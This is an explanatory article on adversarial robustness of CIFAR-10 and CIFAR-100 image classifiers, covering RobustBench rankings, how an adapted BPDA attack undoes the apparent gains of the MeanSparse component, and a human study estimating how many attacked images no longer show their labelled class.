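In April 2026, the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 did not include the new transformers or the networks trained with DRA. The WRN-94-16 was first with 73.71 percent. The WRN-82-8 was third, followed by the redesigned WRN-70-16 and the 2023 record network.

A version of the WRN-94-16 with an added component called MeanSparse ranks second on RobustBench. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28 percent, which would be the best result, but RobustBench ranks it by a lower figure, 73.10 percent, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse succeeded more often.

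MeanSparse changes a trained network by replacing an internal feature's value with the feature's average whenever the two are close. The idea is that small deviations from the average contribute little to ordinary classification, but an attacker can add up their many small effects. The replacement also creates flat regions where a small change to the input doesn't change the feature, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

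The adapted attack avoids this problem with a method called BPDA, which computes the prediction with the unchanged network but replaces the flat component with a smooth function when computing the gradient. The attack can then find harmful changes that AutoAttack missed. RobustBench lists a similar correction for CIFAR-100.

| Test | Network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
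|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, the adapted attack lowers the score of the network with MeanSparse below that of the original network. The apparent gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points are therefore not evidence of greater robustness, and 75.28 and 72.08 percent shouldn't count as records. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, since a stronger attack may always exist. The ordinary WideResNets near the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking have no component like MeanSparse, and RobustBench lists no stronger attack that lowers their scores.

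### How a small change can alter what an image shows

A limit of 8/255 lets an attack change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is meant to keep every image recognisable. But two neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions, changing the contrast between them by up to 16 levels. That can strengthen or weaken a faint edge, and in a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a few such edges may be all that distinguishes a horse's muzzle from a dog's.

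Attacks on an ordinary network rarely use this possibility. Such a network reacts to patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attack can succeed with what looks like faint noise. A robust network ignores most of that noise, so an attack has to change edges, textures and colours that the network uses to recognise objects, often the same ones people use. Earlier work on larger photographs found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

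Bartoldson and colleagues show a test photograph of a horse that looks like a dog after AutoAttack has altered it. The correct label in the benchmark is still "horse", so a network fails if it classifies the image as a dog, even though a person would probably do the same. The researchers call such images invalid.

### The human study

To estimate how common invalid images are, the researchers took the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 gets wrong under AutoAttack. It gets about 630 of these wrong even without an attack. Three people classified the attacked version of every image and marked their confidence as low or higher, then did the same for the original versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

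Each person did at least 21 percent worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and the average drop was 25 percent. GPT-4 got 1,160, or 44 percent, of the attacked images right.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with higher confidence. A single correct answer needed higher confidence because people sometimes guess correctly without recognising anything. Under these rules, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive and call the rest, which show no clear object, ambiguous.

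The study estimates human accuracy at 90.46 percent. It assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and adds the average number they got right among the other 2,629. That average works out at about 1,675, or 64 percent.

The attack caused only part of the remaining 9.5 percent human error. If people did 25 percent better on the original versions of these 2,629 images, they still got between 11 and 15 percent of them wrong, depending on whether the 25 percent is in percentage points or relative to the original score. Those errors make up 3 to 4 percent of the whole test set, so the attack accounts for perhaps 6 of the 9.5 points, close to the 7.27 percent of test images that the study classed as invalid.

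The human figure of 90.46 percent is close to the 89.8 percent limit that the fitted formula gives for perfect images, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for both numbers. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formula's limit depends on a long extrapolation, its other version gives about 87 percent, and the human figure includes errors on unaltered photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also describes a plateau near 90 percent and attributes it to invalid images, but it cites this study and adds no new measurement.

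### Why more images cannot remove this limit

If a permitted change turns a test photograph of a horse into a clear picture of a dog, a classifier that labels images as people do will answer "dog", and the benchmark will count that as an error. Additional training images make the classifier better at recognising dogs, so they don't help it answer "horse", the label the benchmark counts as correct.

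Generated images may even teach the model the opposite. A generator that produces a realistic variety of dogs could produce an image, correctly labelled "dog", within attack range of the horse photograph. Gowal and colleagues had to rule out such conflicts in their argument that generated images could lead to perfect robustness. A larger and more varied pool makes these conflicts more likely.

Adversarial training can move a network away from human judgments, because it attacks each training image but keeps the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even the weaker ten-step attack used in training can turn the horse into something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on such images may learn to answer "horse" where a person would see a dog. It is therefore mathematically possible for a network to score above the limit by ignoring what an attacked image appears to show,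 as long as the permitted changes never turn two test photographs with different labels into the same image. But its answers would then be less like a person's, which is not the purpose of robustness.

### How reliable the human estimate is

All three raters belonged to the research team, so they knew CIFAR-10 and probably knew the study's aim. They had no special training for the task and worked in batches of 100 images, at home or in their offices. With so few raters, one person's habits can noticeably change the average, and a readable image may count as invalid because the raters happened to misread it. The researchers acknowledge the small number of raters and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

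Other choices make the estimate of human accuracy too high. People would surely misclassify a few of the 7,371 images that the study counts as correct for them without testing. More importantly, AutoAttack's changes were designed to fool the WRN-94-16 rather than people. An attack designed to fool people might find misleading versions of many other photographs within the same limit. Attacks on a future network that classifies images more like people do could produce some of these versions, so there could be more than 727 invalid images.

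Invalid images make up only 28 percent of the WRN-94-16's failures, and at least some raters could read the other 72 percent. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and estimated human accuracy to 96.46 percent. Better networks, longer training or more images could still narrow the remaining gap of 17 points.
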